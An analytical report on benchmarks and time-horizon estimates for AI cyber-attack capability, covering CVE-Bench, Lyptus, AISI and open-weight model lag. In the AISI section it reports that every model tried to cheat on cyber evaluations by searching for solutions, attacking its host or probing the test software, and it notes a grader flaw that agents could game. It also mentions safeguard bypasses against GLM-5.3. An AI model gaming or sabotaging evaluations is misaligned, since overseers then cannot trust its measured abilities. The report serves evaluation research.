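CVE-Bench takes its name from the CVE system, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that revise their own methods, describes how the benchmark works. The benchmark's designers chose web applications with vulnerabilities that score at least 9 out of 10 for severity, and set up each application on an isolated server. The agent has to cause a specific kind of damage, such as reading private files, changing the database, logging in as an administrator or taking the service down. Each task has two versions. In the "one-day" version, the agent gets a description of the vulnerability, as an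 attacker would after its publication. In the "zero-day" version, it has to find the vulnerability by probing the application.

These tasks are harder to grade than a CTF because there is no flag to match. The first version of CVE-Bench had a faulty check for an attack that makes a database pause and reads information from the delay. The grader searched the database's logs for the pause command, so an agent could apparently pass by getting the command logged, even if the attack failed. An audit found this and other problems, and *CyberEvolver* uses the corrected version, 2.1.0.

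CyberGym tests a narrower skill. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) explains that the agent receives a description of a vulnerability and the program's source code, and has to produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The flaws are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The agent does not have to do the first and last parts of a real attack, discovering the flaw and turning it into a working break-in. According to the unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, results across the whole dataset likewise apply to bounded tasks with checkable outcomes, not to complete operations.

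The new tasks reduced the share of CTFs among the dataset's longest tasks, but they were already within models' reach when Lyptus added them. In November 2025, Peters noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 80% of CVE-Bench at the first attempt in OpenAI's own tests, twice the rate of GPT-5 three months earlier. If those tasks take a professional 2.4 to 4.6 hours, a model that passes 80% of them should have a 50% horizon well beyond four hours on that benchmark. Lyptus measured only about three hours for newer models on the full dataset. OpenAI may have used an easier version of the tasks or given its model looser limits. Web vulnerabilities may also be easier for models than the human times suggest, in which case the horizon depends on how many of the 291 tasks involve them.

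### Two growth rates and a three-hour horizon

Lyptus tested fifteen models, from GPT-2 to four released in early 2026. Based on the trend through the leading models since 2019, the time horizon doubled every 9.8 months, or grew about 2.3-fold a year. With only the models released since 2024, it doubled every 5.7 months, or grew about 4.3-fold a year.

Only three of the fifteen models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, date from before 2024. The slower rate therefore depends heavily on how well Lyptus measured these three weak models on the shortest tasks, where the human times changed most. The faster rate is based on more models and depends less on those tasks, but it covers only about two years.

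The two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours respectively, each with a budget of 2 million tokens. These horizons were above both trend lines, so either the most recent growth was faster than even the 5.7-month doubling time, or the two models happened to suit the tasks.

Clark and The Decoder quote these horizons without confidence intervals, but a six-minute gap is too small to rank two models on 291 tasks. These intervals can be wide. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lyptus's interval should be narrower, because three hours falls in the middle of its long tasks, while 12 hours was close to the limit of METR's tasks.

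### The rerun with ten million tokens

When Lyptus raised the token budget for GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million to 10 million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months at the faster growth rate.

According to the unsigned summary, however, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. This saves a lot of money, but it can only raise the score, because the model gets another chance at tasks it failed by bad luck without being retested on those it passed by luck. The score would probably have gone up even if the second attempt had used the same budget as the first.

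How much it would go up depends on how consistent the model is. Suppose that its chance of passing a task in one attempt is p and that a second attempt is independent of the first. If it gets the second attempt only after a failure, its chance of passing in the end is

1 − (1 − p)²

This equals 50% when p is about 29%, so the new horizon is the task length at which the original curve has fallen to 29%. With a slope of 0.6, that point is about 1.5 doublings beyond the old horizon, so the horizon would rise from 3.1 to 8.6 hours without any increase in the budget. With a slope of 1.2, it would rise to 5.2 hours.

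Real attempts are not independent. METR found that GPT-5 passed some tasks every time and failed others every time, so a second attempt at those tasks would not change the result. The retry therefore explains less of the increase than this calculation suggests, though it probably explains some. Lyptus could have separated the effect of the retry from that of the larger token budget by rerunning the failed tasks at 2 million tokens, or by running every task again at 10 million.

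The larger token budget must have helped too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own cyber tests that higher token limits gave clearly longer horizons, and concluded that earlier estimates made with small budgets were too low.

The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation. The longest task in the dataset takes 6.8 hours, so the horizon is 54% longer than any task the model attempted. The fitted curve, which has a slope of 0.6, still predicts 59% success on that task, and Lyptus extended the curve to find where success would fall to 50%. A slightly steeper or flatter curve would have reached 50% hours earlier or later. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.3 Codex, with 10 million tokens and a second try, had a horizon longer than the tasks available to test it, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

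The Decoder reports that the researchers took the rerun as a sign that they were underestimating the rate of progress. The rerun is more direct evidence that they were underestimating the horizon. They would also be underestimating the rate if older models gained less from extra tokens, because a fixed budget would then hold back each new generation more than the last. This is plausible, since Kwa and colleagues had found that most models of their time stopped improving well before the cap, but Lyptus would have had to rerun some older models to show it.

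The study's newest models date from early 2026, so its horizons do not cover the larger jump that came in April with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Lyptus Research has put its dataset on Hugging Face to let others refit the curves or add newer models.

### How many months behind the open models are

Lyptus also used its trend to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't monitor its use, ban a user or withdraw it. The lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can get today's best abilities without restrictions.

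A lag in months can be read off a chart of horizons. Start from the open model's horizon, find the date at which the trend line for the leading models passed that value, and count the months from then until the open model's release. Because the trend is exponential, this is the same as

lag = doubling time × log2(trend horizon at the open model's release / open model's horizon)

If the trend stands at two hours when an open model with a one-hour horizon comes out, the open model is one doubling behind.

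Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months. If Lyptus used that trend line, GLM-5 had about half the horizon that the line predicted for its release date. On the slower trend line, half the predicted horizon would mean a lag of 9.8 months. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were above the line, so GLM-5 was further behind them than behind the trend.

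A major advantage of the method is that if all the human times are too long or too short by the same factor, the error affects both horizons equally and cancels. But the estimated lag is sensitive to small errors in the open model's own result, which do not cancel. If GLM-5's true horizon were one and a half times the measured one, its lag would be 2.4 months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counted the months between their release dates, without using time horizons or trend lines. On 70 self-contained cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. It matched them at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technical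 non-experts to tasks for experts. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The gap was wider on AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack through many linked steps. On a 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models in cyber when it came out. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. Still, the results suggest that short tasks overstate the open models' abilities, as these models may be better at individual steps than at keeping a long attack going. If so, Lyptus's estimate of the lag could also be too short for real intrusions.

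Matching models this way avoids any assumption about the shape of the trend, but a match can only fall on the release date of a closed model. If closed models come out two months apart, the lag can't be measured much more precisely than that. AISI also did not tune its software for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag appeared to be shrinking, but the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all predated the April 2026 jump. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. The lag can stay short while the gap in ability grows, because it measures when the leading models passed a certain level, not how far they have advanced since.

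By September, an open model could do some of the same work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. They say the first model with this ability was Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier, but they do not claim that the two models are equally strong. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

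In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, using an index of cyber benchmark scores called the Cyber ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the index as a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had 6 to 7 months before. The index doesn't use human completion times, so mistakes by Lyptus's professionals can't affect it. But a point on the index doesn't correspond to a number of hours of work, and the result depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

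| Estimate | Open model | How the lag was measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | GLM-5 | 50% horizon against the leading closed models | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results on 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Closed model with similar results on 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar progress on a cyber range | just under 7 |
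| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Score on an index of about fifteen benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

The three methods are very different but give similar answers, which is reassuring. However, every open model in the table except DeepSeek V4-Pro comes from Zhipu, so these are largely estimates of how far one company is behind. Epoch and AISI also tested different models in different ways, so the October figure is not evidence that the gap has widened since July.

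Open models may be further behind in cyber than they are overall. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag since January at four months across all abilities. A model several months behind can still do real damage. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

Cost further complicates the comparison, because these tests mostly give open and closed models similar numbers of tokens, while an attacker's budget is in money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, an attacker could make more than forty attempts with the open model for the cost of one with the closed model, though real costs may differ because AISI did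 not run the open models on their developers' own services. Lyptus's rerun suggests that extra tokens and attempts can be worth many months of progress, so the lag at equal cost may be much shorter than the lag at equal tokens. More tokens will not help on every task, since GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's cyber range long before its limit of 100 million tokens.

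## The UK AI Security Institute's estimates, from eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI, which the UK government set up in 2023, estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months. AISI has some advantages over Peters and Lyptus. Developers sometimes give it access to models before release, and it keeps its tasks private, so models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. But because the tasks are private, outsiders can't refit the curves. AISI describes its method mainly in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026.

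### The narrow cyber suite

AISI calculates its horizons from its narrow cyber suite, which consists of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to recover a flag. The skills tested include vulnerability research, web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In July 2026, AISI reported that the full suite had 96 tasks. The 70 tasks it used to compare open and closed models spanned four difficulty levels.

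| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The horizon depends only on how long each task takes a person, not on these levels. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks, which is at least 33 if the suite had 96 tasks at the time. For the rest, it used experts' estimates, which it warns could be too high or too low.

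This is a firmer basis than Peters had in 2025, but it is weakest for long tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few baselines for any of them. The horizons of the strongest models depend most on these tasks. If experts overestimate how long they take, recent horizons are too long and the trend is too steep. Underestimates would have the opposite effect.

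AISI says the suite also covers only some of the skills relevant to real attacks, and that its results do not show how models would perform against real systems with people defending them. AISI tests longer attacks separately on cyber ranges, but in May it had only two ranges, too few to estimate a time horizon.

Flags are easy to grade, but a model can sometimes get one by breaking the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in the analysis had tried to cheat in some of its cyber runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer. Counting these runs as successes would lengthen the horizon, so AISI staff read transcripts before publishing results. To the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating remains in the published figures.

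That check depends on reviewers recognising the cheating. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to try to cheat more often. This is mildly reassuring about the trend, because a constant level of undetected cheating would raise old and new horizons alike. But more capable models may be better at cheating without getting caught, which would make progress look faster than it is.

### A simple agent and 2.5 million tokens

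AISI runs the models in a simple agent, and a better agent would raise their scores. In an experiment for AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on the agent's instructions and tools raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best agent needed about 13% as many tokens as the unoptimised agent to reach a 25% success rate.

AISI gives old and new models the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, because changing the budget would change the results even if the models stayed the same. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from around the start of July 2026, reports that a recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. That is 2.6 doublings, so if AISI had tested last year's models with the small budget and this year's with the large one, the budget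 change alone would have added about a year of apparent progress at its 4.7-month doubling rate.

The cap also keeps the horizon measurable. Without it, the newest models solved so many tasks that AISI could not calculate the task length at which their success would fall to 80%. Cost is a smaller obstacle. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) put the average run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, so five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800 per model.

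The disadvantage is that a fixed cap understates what models can do, especially on long tasks. To measure this, AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the tokens used with the time a person needs. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions and a week-long task costs billions. Those round numbers climb faster than the formula allows, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a cap of 2.5 million starts to matter for tasks of around an hour.

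Individual tasks and models vary a lot around this pattern. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, solved all six of the longest tasks within the cap.

The same cap can also hold some models back more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models ranged from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Mythos Preview (April 2026), and all ten were still improving at that limit. The newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, which helps them under a tight cap, but they could also solve harder tasks, some of which need more tokens than the cap allows.

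McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets, across a wide range of budgets. That seems right. Capping all models at one low budget ensures that a change in budget isn't mistaken for progress, but it can hide real progress in how well models use a large budget.

### What the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result means

AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks similar to those in the narrow cyber suite.

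As with METR's horizons, the 16 minutes are the time a person would take, and the 80% is an average success rate over tasks of that length. Sonnet 4.5 could therefore solve one 16-minute task almost every time and almost always fail another.

The high success rate makes the horizon look short compared with the 50% horizons of Palisade, Peters and Lyptus. A model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes has a 50% horizon of about 79 minutes if the slope is 0.6 per doubling, or about 36 minutes if the slope is 1.2.

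The same model would have a longer horizon with a better agent or more tokens. Someone attacking a real system can choose the agent and the number of tokens, so 16 minutes is closer to a minimum than a maximum for Sonnet 4.5 on tasks like these. The result is very weak evidence of how well the model would do on different tasks, such as persuading an employee to reveal a password.

### Why the estimate changed

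AISI published the eight-month figure in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The 50% horizon had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. That fits an eight-month doubling time, since the horizon would double 3.5 times in the about 28 months between those dates, enough to go from six minutes to 68.

AISI called eight months an estimated upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. One possible reason is that AISI tested later versions of some older models but plotted them at the original release dates. If the later versions were better, the plot overstated the early horizons and understated the growth rate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the findings, applied the doubling only to "some cyber tasks".

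Three months after estimating a doubling time of eight months, AISI produced a new estimate of 4.7 months. This raised the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The two estimates differed in several ways, and AISI has not published how much each difference contributed to the change.

| | November 2025 estimate | February 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8 months | 4.7 months |
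| Success rate | 50% and 80%, with the same result | 80% |
| Models | Leading models since early 2023, not named | Leading models since late 2024 |
| Human times | Experts' estimates | Baselines for over a third of tasks, experts' estimates for the rest |
| Token budget | Not stated | 2.5 million per task |
| Number of tasks | Not stated | Not stated |

The switch to 80% success can't explain the change, because AISI's earlier estimate was eight months at both success rates. The starting date probably explains a large part of it. The February estimate starts with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and so excludes the earlier years, when progress was slower. Lyptus's estimate of the doubling time fell from 9.8 to 5.7 months when it counted only models released since 2024. Both Lyptus's and AISI's estimates fell by about 40%, although Lyptus's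 longer trend went back to 2019.

Both of AISI's figures could describe the same history. An eight-month average doubling time from March 2023 to October 2025 implies 3.9 doublings. If the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since September 2024, 2.8 of those doublings would have come in the last 13 months, leaving only 1.1 for the first 18. So if progress was slow before the reasoning models, the faster rate may have been well under way when AISI made its first estimate.

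New models may also have contributed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex followed in February. The effect of the new human baselines is harder to guess. For example, if experts had overestimated how long the short tasks take, replacing their estimates with measured times would have lowered the early horizons and made the trend steeper.

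AISI describes the change as an acceleration, which is fair if it means that growth has been faster since late 2024 than before. The two estimates are weaker evidence of a speed-up between November and February. AISI also warns that its exponential curve is an imperfect model of past results and not a forecast. Within months, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above the curve, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

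### Leaving out one model at a time

AISI fits its trend only to models that were the most capable at the time, so it has few data points, and one unusual model could skew it. To test for this, AISI refitted the trend with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to yearly growth of 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold. The 4.7-month result therefore doesn't depend on any single model, and every refit gave a doubling time well below eight months.

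However, the range from 4.1 to 5.0 is not a confidence interval, and it does not include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. AISI estimated that uncertainty separately for each model's horizon, using a bootstrap of 1,000 resamples. Leaving out one model at a time can also miss a problem that affects two. If two recent models did well because their developers had trained them heavily on capture-the-flag tasks, then when AISI removed one, the other would still keep the fitted trend steep.

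The test would not detect errors in the human times either. About 17 months passed between September 2024 and February 2026, enough for 3.6 doublings at AISI's rate. If AISI's times were right for short tasks but double what they should be for the tasks that determine the newest models' horizons, there would have been only 2.6 doublings, and the doubling time would be 6.5 months. Every refit would contain the same error, so the results would still agree closely.

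The shape of the curve could cause a similar problem. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that the software tasks hardly get more difficult for models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so time horizons can grow through that range unusually easily. If Sonnet 4.5 was on AISI's trend line, the line ran from about three minutes in September 2024 to about 33 minutes in February 2026, which is almost the same range. AISI's cyber tasks may not have this flat stretch, but if they do, it accounts for part of the 4.7-month pace, and leaving out models would not reveal that.

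A comparison with different tasks is a better check on AISI's human times. AISI fitted METR's software horizons at 80% success, starting in late 2024 and excluding Mythos Preview, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. METR's tasks and human times are separate from AISI's, so a mistake in AISI's times is a less likely explanation for the fast growth. The comparison is less useful for the question about the flat stretch, because Nguyen and Fithian found that stretch in METR's tasks.

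### Horizons with 50 million tokens

In its mid-2026 work on larger budgets, AISI re-estimated horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For the best models at the time, the 80% horizon was about two hours with the smaller budget and about 14 hours with the larger one.

To make the comparison, AISI used what it calls token-censored success rates. McFadyen and colleagues describe the basic idea:

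success rate at budget t = share of attempts that solve the task within t tokens

An attempt that finds the flag after 8 million tokens counts as a success under a 50-million-token budget but a failure under a 2.5-million-token budget. One set of runs with a large budget can therefore supply results for every smaller budget.

AISI then fitted the curve with a penalised logistic regression, which discourages extreme values. This generally helps when a model passes nearly every task and an ordinary fit can't find a stable horizon. It may be why AISI could now give a figure at 50 million tokens, after saying in May that horizons without the cap were impossible to calculate. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks, because the longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours.

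For models released over the previous year, the growth trend was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI did not convert this into a doubling time. If the small-budget trend had a doubling time of 4.7 months, the large-budget one would be about 2.9 months, but the 4.7 months came from an earlier set of models and probably a different fitting method. The size of the effect is therefore less clear than its direction, which is that testing with a 2.5-million-token cap understates both the models' ability and how fast it is growing.

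By late November 2026, AISI had published no newer blog post devoted to time horizons, and its more recent cyber results come from other kinds of test. On 1 December, for example, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest cyber range.

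## What happens to the fit when models solve the longest tasks

In spring 2026, AISI's narrow cyber suite stopped giving precise horizons for the strongest models, because those models rarely failed its long tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In May, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six in every attempt, within the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

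Both models' 80% horizons were well above the earlier 4.7-month trend, but their upper error bars were very large. The vertical axis of AISI's chart, as The Decoder describes it, runs up to four days, which is eight times the length of the longest task. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Because of how a logistic fit works, a better model can get a less precise estimate, or none.

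### Why the fit needs failures

Fitting a logistic curve means choosing the horizon and slope that make the observed results most probable. In practice, a computer maximises

log-likelihood = sum of log p over the passes + sum of log(1 − p) over the failures

where p is the curve's predicted chance of success on each task. A longer horizon raises p everywhere, which makes the passes more probable and the failures less probable. If a model passes most tasks under an hour and fails most tasks over four hours, the two effects balance somewhere in between. The 50% horizon then falls in the region where passes give way to failures.

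If the model solves every task, no finite time horizon fits the results best. A horizon of 100 hours fits better than one of 50 hours, 1,000 hours fits better still, and the estimate keeps growing until the fitting procedure stops.

The best models still fail some tasks, but not necessarily the long ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported a 73% success rate on expert-level CTFs for an earlier version of the model, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. "Expert-level" refers to the experience a task requires, not how long it takes. A specialist can sometimes finish in an hour a task that a beginner could never do. The newer version AISI tested in May was stronger and may have failed fewer of these tasks. But if it solved every task over eight hours, any failures were on shorter tasks.

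Failures on short tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. A steep logistic curve makes failure on a very short task extremely improbable, so even one such failure flattens the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) demonstrated this in a note on modelling assumptions, using its software results for Claude Opus 4.6. When it changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

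### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a suite has 36 tasks, six at each of six lengths: 15 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours and 8 hours. A model attempts each task once. It fails one 1-hour task and one 4-hour task and passes the other 34, including all six 8-hour tasks. The table gives the fitted curve for these results and for several small changes to them.

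| Invented results | Fitted slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon with the slope fixed at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one 1-hour and one 4-hour task | 0.19 | 68,000 hours | 380 hours | 61 hours |
| Fails one 1-hour, one 4-hour and one 8-hour task | 0.49 | 61 hours | 8.7 hours | 36 hours |
| Fails one 4-hour task | 0.65 | 109 hours | 25 hours | 145 hours |
| Fails one 30-minute and one 4-hour task | 0 | none | none | 61 hours |
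| Fails nothing | none | none | none | none |

The original results give a 50% horizon of 68,000 hours, or about 34 years of full-time work, even though no task in the suite takes longer than a working day. Changing one 8-hour task from a pass to a fail shortens that horizon by a factor of about 1,100, although the score only drops from 34 to 33 out of 36.

This happens because the best-fitting curve always matches the observed number of failures and their average length. Averages here are geometric, because the curve uses the logarithm of time. In the original results, the two failures have an average length of 2 hours, not much longer than the suite's average of about 85 minutes, so the fitted curve is almost flat. Adding the 8-hour failure raises their average to more than 3 hours, which makes the curve steeper and lowers the horizon.

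When the failures are at 30 minutes and 4 hours, the geometric mean of their lengths is about 85 minutes. The fitted curve is then flat, with a 94% chance of success at every task length, so it never falls to 80% or 50%.

The example also reproduces the oddity in METR's experiment. A model that fails only the 4-hour task has a fitted 50% horizon of 109 hours, while a worse model that also fails a 1-hour task has a fitted horizon of 68,000 hours.

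AISI's suite is larger, with several attempts at each task, so its estimates are less erratic than these. Still, a few tasks can change an estimate a lot, even in METR's suite of 228. When METR excluded the 15% of tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%.

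### What six passes out of six can prove

Mythos Preview's perfect record on the long tasks is impressive, but six is a small number. Suppose the six tasks are independent random draws from all cyber tasks of that length, and the model can solve a share r of them. The chance that it solves all six is

r × r × r × r × r × r = r^6

If the true success rate r is 80%, the chance of six passes out of six is 26%, so a perfect record would be unremarkable. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 61%, which is therefore the lowest true success rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% one-sided confidence.

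That is enough to conclude that the model's 50% horizon is probably longer than these tasks, provided they are representative, but not enough to conclude the same about the 80% horizon that AISI reports. To show at the same confidence that a model succeeds on at least 80% of tasks of a given length, the model would have to pass 14 out of 14 such tasks. To show at least 90%, it would have to pass 29 out of 29.

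GPT-5.5's record is harder to summarise because AISI does not say how often the model solved the sixth task under the cap. Counting that task as a failure gives five passes out of six, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 42%.

AISI also fits the curve to results from the shorter tasks, so it has more evidence about these models than six results. But success on shorter tasks cannot show where performance starts to decline. Estimating that point requires either tasks long enough for the model to fail or an assumption about the curve's shape.

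More attempts at the same six tasks would not fix this. In its other cyber tests of recent models, AISI made five attempts per task. At that rate, passing every attempt at six tasks would give 30 passes, and treating them as independent would raise the lower limit on the success rate from 61% to 90%. But attempts at the same task are not independent, because if a task happens to suit the model, the model will probably pass it all five times.

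This is a large effect in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs by one AI system on one task, and found that 83% of the sets were unanimous, either all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that METR's type of curve predicts, only about 60% would have been. Statisticians often describe such data by an effective sample size:

effective number of results = total number of runs / (1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation)

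If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.8, 30 runs split evenly across six tasks provide about as much information as seven independent results. If the correlation is 1, they provide as much as six. Extra runs help show whether the model solves a task reliably or got lucky once, but they provide no information about tasks outside the suite.

Even the 61% figure may be too high, because the six tasks are not a random sample. All are self-contained exercises with a flag to recover. If two tasks depend on the same technique, they also give less evidence than two unrelated tasks would.

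### Why the bootstrap can't fill the gap

The error bars on AISI's chart come from a hierarchical bootstrap. AISI resamples a model's real results by drawing tasks from the suite at random, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. For each task drawn, it resamples that task's runs in the same way. It fits a curve to the resampled data, records the 80% horizon, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The outer band on the chart covers the middle 95% of these horizons, and the inner band covers the middle 50%.

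AISI is right to draw whole tasks first, because runs on the same task are correlated. Drawing from a pool of all the runs would treat 30 runs on six tasks as 30 independent pieces of evidence. Kwa and colleagues describe a third level in METR's bootstrap, which draws families of similar tasks before drawing the tasks within them. AISI mentions only tasks and runs. If some of its long tasks are close variants of each other, its error bars are too narrow.

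The procedure is also why the upper error bars are so large. In a suite of around 100 tasks, a random redraw leaves out any given task about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5 had only one long task that it did not always solve, so in more than a third of the artificial datasets it has no failures on long tasks, and little in the data limits how high the estimated horizon can go. In the invented example, leaving out the failed 8-hour task has much the same effect as changing it to a pass, which raised the 50% horizon from 61 hours to 68,000.

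The original data contain no failures by Mythos Preview on long tasks, so none of the 1,000 bootstrapped datasets can contain one either. All the variation in its estimated horizon comes from the other results, such as which failures on shorter tasks get drawn and how often. If AISI bootstrapped only the success rate on the six long tasks, it would get 100% every time and an error bar of zero width, whereas the direct calculation gives a range from 61% to 100%. The lower end of Mythos Preview's error bar is therefore probably too high, and the upper end depends mainly on the shape of the curve.

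The bootstrap also cannot account for kinds of task that the suite lacks. It treats the available tasks as representative of all the tasks that could have been included. If none of the six long tasks requires, say, reverse engineering a large program with no documentation, no redraw will include a task that does. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might contain long tasks that are harder or easier for models than the present ones, which would lower or raise the horizons.

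### When the long tasks' times are wrong

Experts estimated the lengths of most of the six long tasks. AISI has not published how accurate these estimates are, but METR has studied the same problem in its own suite. From tasks with several successful baselines, METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. From tasks that were estimated first and baselined later, it calculated that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. If AISI's experts are about as accurate and the 12-hour figure is an estimate, the true length of that task could easily be anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

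The tasks rated longest on an imprecise measure are more likely to be overestimates, so the errors don't simply cancel out. Some of AISI's six long tasks probably take less than eight hours, while some tasks rated at five or six hours probably take more. If all six were half as long as AISI estimates, Mythos Preview's perfect record would cover tasks of four to six hours.

METR used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate") to estimate how much these errors affect the horizon. METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizon changed as the error grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. It had little effect on the 50% horizons of models older than Opus 4.5, because those horizons are further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

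The 36% is very uncertain. In METR's simulations, adding about as much error as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes increased it by 150%. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%.

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for uncertainty in human times made METR's confidence intervals 14% wider. That increase is modest, but METR's suite has many more long tasks than AISI's. Errors in the human times average out much less when six tasks determine the result.

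### Longer tasks

Only adding longer tasks provides the missing failures without making the test artificial. METR has done this twice. It reported that the first time, in January 2026, the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon.

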